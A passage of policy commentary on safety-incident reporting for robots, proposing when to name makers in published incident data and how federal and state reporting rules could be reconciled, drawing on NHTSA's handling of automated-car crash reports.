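Companies are also right to worry about rankings, since better touch sensors can make a robot look worse. One compromise is to publish severe and moderate incidents with the maker's name from the start, but near misses and emergency stops only as totals for each type of robot until auditors have checked a full year of data. Buyers would have less information in that first year, but makers would have less reason to interpret the new definitions narrowly.

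The complaint about duplicate state rules also has merit. NHTSA acknowledges that some states have duplicate or additional reporting requirements for automated cars, and it wants federal rules to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork. But NHTSA can't share the confidential parts of crash reports with states, so California has good reason to demand its own copy. For robots, Congress could let the federal system share full reports with any state that agrees to keep the confidential parts private. In return, Congress could bar states from requiring a second report of the same event while federal reporting is mandatory.
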